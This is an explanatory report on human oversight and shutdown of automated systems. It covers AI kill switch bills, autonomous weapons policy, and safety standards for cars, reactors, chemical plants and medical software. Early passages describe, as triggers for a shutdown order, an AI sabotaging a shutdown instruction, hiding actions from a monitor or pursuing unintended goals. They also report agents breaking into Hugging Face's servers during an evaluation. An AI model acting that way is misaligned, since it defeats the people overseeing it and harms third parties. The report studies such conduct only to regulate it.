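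An order requires a finding that a "covered incident" has occurred. This can be unintended conduct by the AI that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. It can also be an event that has not yet hurt anyone, such as a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitor or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. These early triggers matter because they allow an order before people die.

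The bill is less specific about speed. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. The secretary of homeland security would then consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence before issuing an order, and the company would have to confirm "as soon as practicable" that it had complied. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force during the review. This process could stop a harm that develops over days or weeks, but only the company can act in time when a harm develops in minutes, and the bill doesn't require it to act without an order.

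Defying an order could bring fines of up to $20 million a day. A company must earn at least $500 million a year from its system to be covered, and 25 days of maximum fines would equal that amount.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, summarizes the act as including a graduated response, from an initial slowdown to a full shutdown. The draft requires any order to be proportionate to the incident. But when the department writes the rules on what companies must be able to do, it only has to consider graduated measures, such as slowing the system or disabling one capability. If it leaves them out, a company might have few options short of cutting off users.

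The bill does not count incidents during structured testing. That might have excluded the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because OpenAI's agents broke in during an internal evaluation. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) adds that the model involved was unreleased, whereas the bill covers systems offered to others. The sponsors cited the intrusion in support of the bill, but the draft was written before the intrusion was disclosed, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026). The bill defines red-teaming, a form of adversarial testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion no longer applies once an agent attacks someone else's servers. Settling this in the bill's text would be safer than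 leaving it to a court.

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, said the AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States and make the company, rather than the government, responsible for using it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single objection can stop. According to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Senator Rand Paul objected that the requirement was so open-ended that it could extend to search engines and software that analyses drug prescriptions. He proposed a committee to study the risks first, and Kennedy refused because of the delay. The objection blocked the fast procedure but did not defeat the bill. Representative Tom Kean introduced a House bill with the same name on 24 September.

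The Stop Rogue AI Act concerns organisations with AI agents running on their networks. A company may not know which agents its employees and suppliers have started, and it can't stop an agent it doesn't know about. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026), NIST would write standards for keeping an inventory of agents, verifying who built and operates them, monitoring them and revoking their access at any time. Federal agencies and contractors would have to apply these safeguards when buying and deploying agents. The standards would be guidance for other organisations.

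| Bill | Who can stop the system | Trigger | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The developer, on the government's order | A covered incident | In the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026 |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | The developer's own judgement | Fast-track passage failed in the Senate on 16 September; House bill introduced on 24 September |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | The organisation whose network the agent uses | The organisation's own judgement | Introduced in the House on 9 September |

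Lieu wanted Congress to pass his bill before its term ended in early January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it was still unclear what form the new Congress's work on AI would take.

### Can a shutdown do more harm than good?

Lieu argues in *AI already too powerful* that an emergency is the wrong time to invent a procedure. He says that without a law, the government has no agreed thresholds and no options between doing nothing and a shutdown with worldwide effects. Even people who doubt that an AI system will ever escape control can accept this argument, because a serious software fault could also require a quick, orderly stop.

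One objection is that the switch may not reach the system. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point notes that AI runs on phones, laptops and data centre networks, and that someone would have to find all of it before shutting it down. This problem is most serious for models whose weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, can be downloaded, because a developer can close its own service but can't switch off a copy on someone else's computer. The objection is weaker for the AI Kill Switch Act's main target, commercial services that companies host for their customers.

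A more general objection is that stopping a system can itself cause harm once other services depend on it. In the same article, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that workflows built around a model could fail overnight, and that officials could do economic damage by using the switch too readily. A hospital that relies on a model to sort urgent cases, for example, would lose it when every other customer did.

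The trade-off can be put in simple terms. Let *H* be the harm that a faulty system would cause if it kept running, *p* the probability that the fault is real and a shutdown would prevent that harm, and *D* the harm that the shutdown itself would cause. Stopping the system is worthwhile if

*p* × *H* > *D*

Suppose the fault would cause $1 billion in damage and the shutdown would cost customers $50 million. Officials should stop the system once they think the fault is more than 5% likely. If customers have backups that cut the cost of a shutdown to $5 million, the threshold falls to 0.5%. Fallback planning therefore both limits the damage from a shutdown and lets people intervene earlier, on weaker evidence, when there may still be time to prevent harm.

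Darren Guccione of Keeper Security, another security company, recommends in the ITPro article that organisations list their AI models, trace which critical processes depend on them, and prepare a fallback for each process. Montana's original bill would have required something similar of infrastructure operators, including a test. The AI Kill Switch Act draft places less emphasis on fallbacks. The department would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and could require a developer to move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version of the model, but the draft would not require customers to be able to work without the model.

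A written plan may also fail in practice. An earlier version of a model may have the same fault as the current one, and a rival provider may lack the capacity to take on thousands of new customers within an hour. Going back to manual work requires staff who still know how to do it, and Bainbridge expected these skills to fade. A utility could test its plan by running a plant without its AI for one supervised shift at a quiet time of year.

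Few organisations seem ready to shut down an active AI agent in real time. In a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, 79% said their organisations had no tested way to do so, ITPro reported. Kiteworks is a data security software company, so it has a commercial interest in the finding. The survey also relied on professionals' own reports and did not test shutdowns.

### Directive 3000.09 and the review of autonomous weapons

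With weapons, a fallback is often unavailable. A ship that switches off its missile defences during an attack is in more danger than before.

The US Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

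The directive requires both kinds of weapon to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not set a level or require a person to approve each shot. US officials have explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgement can include deciding where, when and why to use a weapon. A commander who activates a system for ten minutes in an empty stretch of sea can exercise judgement in this sense without seeing any of its targets in advance.

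Other requirements make the phrase more specific. Developers must test weapons under realistic conditions, and operators need clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system and an interface they can readily understand. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or request further human input. A semi-autonomous weapon that loses contact with its operator must not start choosing its own targets.

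Most autonomous weapons also need approval from top officials, including the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The officials check, among other things, whether the weapon meets the directive's requirements on human judgement and testing. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

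Some autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review. The most important exemption covers supervised systems that defend a crewed ship, vehicle or base against attacks that arrive very quickly or in overwhelming numbers. The targets must be materiel, such as incoming missiles, rather than people. Exempt systems must still meet the requirements for design, testing and legal review.

Such a defence is automated because there is so little time to respond. A missile that appears over the horizon 25 kilometres from a ship and flies at 300 metres per second will arrive in about 83 seconds. If ten missiles appear together and an operator must approve a response to each in turn, the operator has about eight seconds per decision, before subtracting the time an interceptor needs to reach its target. If the missiles fly three times as fast, the operator has less than three seconds per decision.

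This explains why the crew can't approve every shot, but not why the system should need less review before anyone fields it. Senior officials have months for that review, and careful checks in advance matter most when the operator will have almost no time to correct a mistake. The better argument for the exemption is that navies and armies have used such defences for decades, against a narrow class of targets and to protect their own people. But a system can mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, as US Patriot batteries did in 2003. Limiting the system to materiel targets doesn't rule out that error, because a crewed aircraft is still materiel.

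### Human control over nuclear weapons

After meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the two countries' first joint statement of this kind. It is a political commitment rather than a treaty, and it does not define human control or provide a way for either side to verify the other's practice.

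In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States had already made a broader commitment to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it in a similar statement that year. The word "informing" matters because an AI system could wrongly report incoming missiles and draft the options for responding. The president would still make the decision, as the Lima statement requires, but would be relying on false information and may have only minutes to question it.

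Congress declared in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 that the use of AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. This statement of policy comes with no penalty or inspection. A stricter 2023 bill, which Lieu also sponsored, would have barred federal funding for an autonomous weapon that launches a nuclear weapon without "meaningful human control", but Congress did not pass it before that term ended.

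Under the nuclear commitments, a weapon is not launched if a person cannot decide in time. This favours delay over speed, unlike the exemption for missile defences. It is a reasonable default for a country whose submarines could still retaliate after a first strike. A country that feared losing its whole arsenal in the first few minutes would have a stronger incentive to automate.

### The UN talks and "meaningful human control"

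States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular arms such as blinding lasers. In 2019 they agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles, including that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use these weapons. In 2023 the treaty's members asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible instrument and report to the Seventh Review Conference in November 2026. The members left open whether the instrument would be a treaty.

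By the end of 2025, the group's chair had produced a draft calling for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a compromise between the American term and the one many other states prefer. At the group's September session that year, 42 states declared the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, but negotiations had not begun by the end of the year.

The CCW decides by consensus, so any one member that opposes a treaty can prevent the review conference from opening negotiations. The UN General Assembly decides by vote, and in December 2024 it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and arranged consultations in New York for the following year. The Assembly could also vote to start treaty negotiations, as it did in 2016 for the treaty banning nuclear weapons. A treaty on autonomous weapons would bind only the states that joined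 it, and those with the most advanced weapons might stay out.

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. The phrase appealed to many states because it is hard to oppose, but it doesn't specify what a person must do. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre tried to define this in a 2015 primer. They argued that people must make informed and conscious decisions about using a weapon and have enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful. The weapon must also be properly designed and tested, and its operators trained. These conditions resemble those of Sterz and colleagues for effective oversight, but they focus on whether attacks are lawful.

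The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a less direct form of control in 2018. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it. An operator might not need to be able to intervene. This standard suits weapons that act too fast for anyone to stop, but it is hard for inspectors to check whether a system responds to moral reasons.

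In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, and on those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on the type of target and the duration, area and scale of use, along with human supervision that allows timely intervention. Many states support a similar combination of bans and regulation.

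The United States has argued that the existing law of war governs these weapons, and it prefers the word "judgment" to "control" because a person can use a weapon responsibly without controlling it continuously. Russia also considers existing law sufficient and has opposed a new treaty. China has supported a ban on "unacceptable" weapons, but has defined them so narrowly that the ban would cover very few. One of its criteria is that nobody can stop the weapon after it starts, so a manufacturer could avoid the ban by adding a way to stop it.

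Missile defence on a ship causes little disagreement among these positions, since the targets are missiles, the area is small and the crew can switch the system off. A drone that spends several hours searching a town for a certain type of military vehicle is more divisive. The US directive would allow it after senior review if commanders could exercise appropriate judgement over its use. Under China's definition, a working recall command would be enough to exempt it from the ban. The Red Cross's limits on duration, area and the presence of civilians would probably rule out the mission, even if the operator could recall the drone at any time.

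## Safety standards that limit how much a human can be relied on

A rule can require that an operator be able to recall a drone even if no one has estimated how often the operator would do so in time. Engineers who build cars, reactors and chemical plants have made such estimates for decades, because they have to decide how much protection the equipment must provide. Their standards take into account how severe a harm would be and how likely a person is to prevent it, and they set stricter requirements for the equipment when the person is less likely to succeed.

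### How ISO 26262 counts on the driver

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. It first appeared in 2011, and the current edition dates from 2018. Engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales.

| Scale | What it rates | Lowest class | Highest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | How badly people could be hurt | S0, no injuries | S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries |
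| Exposure | How likely the vehicle is to be in a situation where the malfunction is dangerous | E0, incredible | E4, high probability |
| Controllability | Whether the people involved can avoid the harm by reacting in time | C0, controllable in general | C3, difficult to control or uncontrollable |

The people involved are usually drivers, but a pedestrian who jumps out of the way also counts. An annex to the standard gives percentages for the controllability classes. At C1, at least 99% of drivers or other road users can usually avoid the harm. At C2, at least 90% can, as Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* quotes from the annex, and at C3, fewer than 90% can.

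Together the three classes determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D and sets how rigorously a manufacturer must develop and test the system. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives a shortcut based on the sum of the class numbers. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. With a lower total, or a zero on any scale, there is no ASIL and ordinary quality management is enough. The target for dangerous random hardware failures is fewer than one per 100 million hours of operation at ASIL D, compared with one per 10 million at ASIL C.

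*Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018) applies the standard's first edition to a generic system that steers a car to keep it in its lane. In one scenario, the system steers too little while the car is travelling at more than 100 km/h on a divided highway, and the car leaves the road and hits a rigid obstacle. The severity is S3, and the exposure is E4 because cars spend more than 10% of their operating time in such conditions. With these two ratings fixed, the required level depends only on the driver's ability to avoid the crash.

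| Controllability | Drivers who can avoid the harm | Total with S3 and E4 | Required level |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | Below 90% | 10 | ASIL D |
| C2 | At least 90% | 9 | ASIL C |
| C1 | At least 99% | 8 | ASIL B |

The crash is equally bad in all three rows, so optimistic assumptions about drivers' ability to recover weaken the requirement for the software without making anyone safer. If engineers assume that 99% of drivers can recover but only 90% can, ten times as many failures will end in harm as they expected. Boeing's assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond to a fault played a similar role in the design of the 737 MAX.

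Becker and colleagues considered Level 2 automation, in which the system controls both steering and speed while the driver supervises. They noted reports of drivers who did not pay attention despite warnings in the owner's manual. In the studies they cited, disengaged drivers took anywhere from 0.7 to about 10 seconds to respond. They therefore assessed Level 2 twice, and found that a failure to steer enough needs ASIL B if the design ensures that the driver stays engaged and ASIL D if it doesn't.

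Excessive steering needed ASIL D in both cases, presumably because a sudden swerve leaves even an attentive driver too little time to react. The ASIL also depends on what control the driver still has. If the brakes cause an unwanted sideways movement, the driver can still steer, so it may get a lower ASIL than one caused by the steering.

The percentages make the ratings look more precise than they are. Electronic Design points out that engineers have to make many assumptions to arrive at an ASIL, even with the annex. C3 also covers everything from a hazard that 89% of drivers could avoid to one that nobody could. Severity alone never determines the level. A potentially fatal event can be rated ASIL A if the situation almost never occurs, or get no ASIL if drivers can also easily control it, even though, as Becker and colleagues note, the harm is no less severe.

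A driverless car has nobody to take control. Becker and colleagues found no clear guidance in the standard for this case and chose C3, the most conservative class. According to *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020), older steering or braking components designed for a car with an attentive driver may also have to meet a higher ASIL once an automated system relies on them, which makes the vehicle more expensive.

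### Time and severity in MIL-STD-882E

The US Department of Defense's safety standard MIL-STD-882E, *System Safety* (2012), contains a more explicit rule about time. The standard applies to hardware and software in all kinds of defence systems. It combines severity with probability for hardware, but for software it replaces probability with the degree of control the software has, because engineers can rarely estimate from historical data how often a particular piece of software will fail.

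There are five software control categories:

- Category 1, autonomous: the software controls potentially dangerous hardware, and no person or device can detect a problem and intervene safely in time to prevent an accident.
- Category 2, semi-autonomous: the software controls such hardware but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene. The category also includes displays that tell an operator to take a predetermined action immediately.
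- Category 3, redundant fault tolerant: the software issues a command that someone or something else must complete, or provides information for critical decisions. Several independent mechanisms also protect against each hazardous condition.
- Category 4, influential: the software provides safety-related information, but the operator doesn't have to act on it to avoid an accident.
- Category 5, no safety impact: the software neither controls hazardous hardware nor provides safety-significant information.

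For the urgent displays in category 2, the standard assumes that the operator has no more time to act than the action requires. It therefore gives the software little credit for having an operator, and it puts a warning screen in the same category as software that directly moves the hardware.

The standard then crosses these categories with severity. The result is a criticality index, with 1 requiring the most work.

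| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, developers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. At index 2 they don't have to analyse the code, and at index 3 they don't have to analyse the design or the code. Index 4 requires only safety testing.

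Under the matrix, being able to intervene counts for less when an accident would be more severe. If an accident would be critical, such as one that could put three people in hospital, having time for an independent mechanism to intervene lowers the requirement from index 1 to index 2. If it could kill someone, the index stays at 1. Prior approval, such as a person confirming each command before a weapon fires, isn't enough on its own for category 3, which also requires redundant protection. Even with that protection, if the hazard could be fatal, the only step developers can skip is analysing the code.

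The standard's order of precedence for reducing risk also puts reliance on people last. Designers should first try to eliminate a hazard, then reduce it by changing the design, then add engineered safety features, then add warning devices. Procedures and training address the remaining risk, and the standard advises against using them as the only protection against catastrophic and critical hazards.

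However, the highest level on its severity scale, catastrophic, starts at a single death or a loss of $10 million, so an accident that could kill one person gets the same index as one that could kill hundreds. A programme can also skip the required work if it records the resulting risk and the responsible official accepts it.

### The first 30 minutes of a nuclear accident

Nuclear engineers use time limits more directly. When a large pipe breaks in a reactor, many alarms can sound within a minute, and the crew has to work out what has failed before responding. Safety analysts therefore commonly assume that operators take no action for an initial period, often 30 minutes, though operators may act sooner in a real accident. The analysts must show that the plant would stay within its safety limits for that period without operator action.

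The length of the period varies. Germany has long used 30 minutes, and the British regulator, in its safety assessment principles, expects automatic protection against faults that develop in less than about 30 minutes. The designers of the EPR, a French-German reactor, assumed 30 minutes for actions in the control room and an hour for actions elsewhere in the plant, where someone first has to walk to the equipment. Japanese practice and analyses of older American boiling water reactors used 10 minutes. The International Atomic Energy Agency's design requirements call for automatic safety actions wherever a prompt response is necessary and allow manual action only if operators have enough time, without setting a single period for all cases.

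The American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8, first published in 1984 and revised in 1994 and 2019, covers operator response times. The earlier editions separated the time to diagnose an event from the time to carry out the response, and allowed more time for diagnosis in rarer, more serious classes of accident. Suppose the crew gets 20 minutes for diagnosis and needs four more to switch pumps to a second water tank. If the first tank could run dry after 22 minutes, the crew would be two minutes late, so the switch has to be automatic.

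The 30-minute period is a convention with a safety margin, not a measurement of how long every crew needs. It is too short for an action that takes an hour and may be too strict for a simple one that crews practise every month. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission allows some flexibility. Its review guidance for manual backups to digital protection systems calls for a comparison of the time available with the time required, and for validation with real crews, typically on a simulator. A plant can therefore receive credit for operator actions only after providing evidence.

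### How much an alarm is worth in a chemical plant

Process engineers quantify the operator's reliability in layer of protection analysis, a common method for chemical plants and refineries. They estimate how often a dangerous event would start and how much each independent safeguard reduces the chance that it ends in an accident. They typically assume that an operator responding to an alarm will fail to prevent the accident one time in ten, so this safeguard reduces the chance by a factor of ten. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, used this value in its 2001 handbook even when the operator had 40 minutes to respond. IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industry, also allows engineers to assume at most a factor of ten for a plant's ordinary control system, which usually produces the alarms.

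For example, if a tank's level control fails once every ten years, the tank could overflow at a rate of 0.1 times a year. The total risk reduction it needs is

required reduction = rate of dangerous events ÷ tolerable rate of accidents

If an overflow would only contaminate the ground, the company might tolerate one in 1,000 years, so it needs to reduce the frequency by a factor of 100. The operator provides a factor of ten, and automatic or physical safeguards must provide the other ten. If an overflow could cause a deadly fire, the company might tolerate only one in 100,000 years, so it needs a factor of 10,000. The operator still provides ten, and the other safeguards, which might include an automatic shut-off valve on the inlet, must provide the remaining 1,000. The safeguards must provide more of the reduction as the severity of the accident increases, because the operator's factor stays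 at ten.

A company can claim even the factor of ten only if the alarm is clear, the operator knows what to do and has time to do it, and the alarm does not depend on the component whose failure started the event. If the level sensor fails and the alarm relies on the same sensor, the operator gets no warning and the company can claim no credit. An AI system's confidence score would fail the independence condition too if the flaw that produced a wrong output also made the score high.

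The value of one in ten describes a typical operator under good conditions, so a crew that faces hundreds of alarms an hour could do far worse. But because the method states its assumption as a number, an inspector can ask a plant to justify the factor of ten, which isn't possible under a law that only requires a human reviewer.

### Ten seconds to take over a car

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways and similar roads without pedestrians or oncoming traffic. The original version limited them to 60 km/h. The version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h (United Nations, *UN Regulation No. 157*, 2023). While the system is active, it must manage all situations, including its own failures. The driver can look away from the road but must remain available to take over.

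When the system can't continue, it issues a transition demand, which is a request for the driver to take control. It must keep driving in the meantime and make the warning more insistent within four seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, it starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, which stops the car with its hazard lights on. The system must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting this manoeuvre, but it can start at once if the car or the system has a severe failure. The car should stop in the safest area it can reach, such as a hard shoulder, or otherwise in its lane.

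At 130 km/h, a car travels about 361 metres in ten seconds. Under the regulation, the car should brake at no more than 4 m/s² during the minimum risk manoeuvre, so stopping takes at least another nine seconds and 163 metres. For a planned event, such as leaving the motorway, the system must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop beforehand even if the driver never reacts. If the car stays at 130 km/h until the manoeuvre starts, the system must issue the demand at least 524 metres before the event.

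Some hazards appear much closer. The regulation defines an imminent collision risk as one that the car can't avoid by braking at less than 5 m/s². A car travelling at 130 km/h reaches this point about 130 metres from a stationary obstacle, a distance it covers in less than four seconds. The system must then carry out an emergency manoeuvre itself by braking as hard as necessary, swerving if appropriate, or both, because there isn't enough time to ask the driver.

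The regulation also requires the system to check that the driver could respond. It must detect within about a second if the driver has left the seat. It must also look for signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movements. If fewer than two of these have confirmed in the last 30 seconds that the driver is available, the system gives a warning and issues a transition demand no more than 15 seconds later. A driver who falls asleep right after the last check could sleep for up to 45 seconds before the demand, and for at least ten more before the car starts its minimum risk manoeuvre, which is acceptable only because the system continues to drive.

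The regulation sets a minimum of ten seconds before the fallback starts, which doesn't mean every driver will be ready by then. Simulator studies have measured a wide range of takeover times. If a driver grabs the wheel after three seconds without having understood the traffic, the system may switch off and leave them without the fallback. To reduce this risk, the regulation requires protection against accidental deactivation and requires the car's displays to suspend videos and other non-driving content automatically when a demand begins.

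A different UN regulation covers driver assistance systems that don't take over the whole driving task. Under that regulation, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the driver remains responsible at all times. Regulation 157 sets stricter requirements for the system because it lets the driver stop watching.

### Medical software and time-critical decisions

Regulators of medical software face a related problem, because doctors are supposed to check the software's advice but sometimes can't do so in time. In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national authorities, published a framework that sorts software into four categories of impact, from I (lowest) to IV (highest). The category depends on both the patient's situation and the role of the software's output.

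| Patient's situation | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives clinical management | Output informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Software that identifies a stroke on a scan so that doctors can treat it immediately would be in category IV. If it only provided background information on strokes for a doctor to consider, it would be in category II. It would be two categories lower because its output is further from the treatment, much as a controllable hazard gets a lower ASIL. The matrix accounts for the doctor's role, but it has no equivalent of ISO 26262's 90% and 99% figures, so it includes no estimate of how often doctors catch the software's errors.

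US law relies even more on health professionals' judgment. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software from being classed as a medical device if health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely primarily on them. The exemption doesn't cover certain software, such as programs that analyse medical images.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains how it applies these conditions in its guidance on clinical decision support software. Under the January 2026 version, software for time-critical decisions still generally falls outside the exemption, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. A program that warns a nurse that a patient is about to collapse would therefore normally be a device, and its manufacturer would need to meet the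 FDA's requirements for devices of that kind even with the nurse present.

The 2026 version is more lenient in other respects. For instance, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that offers a single recommendation because only one option is clinically appropriate, as long as the software meets the other conditions. This may be reasonable, since a list of bad alternatives doesn't help a doctor think, but a doctor who sees only one option may also find it easier to accept without checking. The guidance isn't binding, and it sets no threshold in minutes for when a decision is time-critical.

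Like the Cures Act, California's regulations on automated decisions spare a business some duties if a qualified person makes the decision. The FDA's treatment of urgent cases suggests also checking whether that person has enough time.

### A safe state instead of an override

Laws that rely on prior approval, such as Canada's directive, require more human decisions as the stakes rise. When severe harm could occur quickly, the engineering standards instead call for automatic protection that brings the system to a safe state. They allow people to override it but don't depend on them to do so.

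The disagreement arises partly because the sources discuss different kinds of system. Prior approval works for a benefits application because the application can stay pending while an officer considers it, whereas a car heading for a stationary lorry can't wait for its driver to decide. Waiting may still harm an applicant who has no income. If software proposes to cut someone's existing benefit, a department could keep paying until an officer has reviewed the proposal. Continued payment would then be the safe state, and a slow review would cost the department money rather than leave the recipient without food.

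In engineering, whether a state is safe often depends on people. Becker and colleagues describe several ways to handle a fault in a lane centring system. A fail-passive system simply switches off. A fail-safe system detects the fault, for example when two controllers disagree, and moves to a safe state. Switching off may be safe if the driver has both hands on the wheel, but it can leave nobody steering if the driver is reading a message. A fail-operational system has enough redundancy to keep steering after a first fault, which suits vehicles whose drivers may not be ready to take over.

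A fully automated car's equivalent of a safe state is a minimal risk condition, such as being stopped on the hard shoulder. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* explains that the car needs redundancy across most of its elements, so that no single fault can prevent it from reaching that condition. This is demanding because the same electrical fault that disables the main computer could also disable the brakes.

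In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) propose rating whether a car can hand control to its own fallback in time, instead of whether a driver could avoid the harm. They call this transferability. The deadline is the fault-tolerant time interval, roughly the time between a fault and the hazard it would cause. The classes run from T0, for a seamless switch to a redundant system, to T3, for a car with no achievable fallback.

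They also distinguish what a fallback is designed to do from what it can do on a particular road. Suppose the designers claim T1 because the car can pull over if its main computer fails. In a tunnel without a hard shoulder, tests might show that it can only stop in its lane, and not always in time, which corresponds to T2. That is one class short of the claim, so the manufacturer would have to qualify the claim, test further or keep the car out of such tunnels.

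To support a class, a manufacturer would have to report the lower confidence bound of the success rate rather than the rate itself. This matters when there are few tests. For example, a car that succeeds in all of 50 independent tests has shown, with 95% confidence, only that its success rate is above about 94%. Shinde and colleagues present the classes as a supplement for standards bodies to consider and leave the acceptance thresholds open. Most of them work for consultancies or for Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving lorries, so the industry would be helping to write the measure that others use to judge it.

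In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, notes that the UN regulation, now numbered 185, had late changes, including to its fallback requirements.

Automatic protection can also do harm. A car that stops in its lane on a false alarm may be hit from behind, and a reactor that shuts down unnecessarily takes power off the grid. How safe a "safe state" is therefore depends on how well the designers understood the conditions that will surround the system when it enters that state.

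### Do these standards work for learned systems?

Much of this engineering assumes that a system works as designed until something breaks, but a system that learns from data can make a dangerous mistake while all its parts work. For example, a camera may capture a clear image of a white lorry, and the network may classify the lorry as bright sky. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, so a separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from inadequate specifications or performance. According to ISO (2022), acceptable safety requires the absence of unreasonable risk from both kinds of hazard. In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI in road vehicles.

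The limits on how much credit a human can be given also suit learned systems, because they depend on people and time. A driver who needs eight seconds to understand the traffic needs them whether the fault lies in a broken wire or in a neural network. The old estimates may even be too generous for learned systems, because a broken sensor can trigger a warning, but a network's mistaking a lorry for sky does not in itself trigger one. Regulation 157 requires a car to recognise every situation in which it must hand over control. If it fails to recognise one, the driver does not get ten seconds to take over and has only whatever time they gain by happening to look up.

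The standards' requirements for software are harder to apply to AI. MIL-STD-882E has the advantage that it doesn't require a probability of software failure, which nobody could calculate for a new AI model. But its strictest index relies on analysis of the code, and a neural network's code reveals little about its behaviour, which depends mostly on its trained weights. A speaker at a 2023 conference of the NDIA, an American defence industry association, pointed out that the standard contained no guidance on AI and machine learning and was under revision. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists an amended edition from September of that year as current.

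Car makers also face gaps when they apply ISO 26262's development requirements to machine-learned components, according to earlier work by Salay and Czarnecki that Shinde and colleagues cite. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) argues for testing how AI performs on inputs unlike its training data. A low failure rate in testing supports a safety claim only for similar conditions, so a million kilometres driven in sunny California are little evidence of how a car will perform in a snowstorm in Norway.

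Designers can deal with this by putting the protection outside the learned system. An independent radar could trigger the brakes when an object is too close, even if the camera's network detects nothing. A payment limit in a bank's own software could block an AI agent's oversized transfer whether or not the agent detects the error. Engineers can analyse and test such simple safeguards with the old methods. These safeguards work best where designers can express danger as a measurable limit, such as a distance, a temperature or a sum of money. No such limit separates a fair rejection of a job applicant from an unfair one, or a correct diagnosis from a plausible wrong one.

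## Formal models of who should have the last word

When no measurable limit separates a right output from a wrong one, designers have to decide whose judgement prevails if a person and a system disagree. Letting the person prevail can do more harm than good, even though it looks cautious, because people sometimes override correct outputs, and those mistakes can be more harmful than the errors they catch. Designers can use simple mathematical models to identify which facts would settle the question, but not to find out how well people perform.

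### When an override is worth having

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, provide a criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It compares their expected costs. Suppose a failure occurs with probability *p*, missing it costs *L*, and a false alarm costs *K*, with both costs counted relative to a correct decision. A detector that misses a share *m* of failures and raises a false alarm in a share *f* of normal cases has an expected cost of

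*p* × *m* × *L* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *K*

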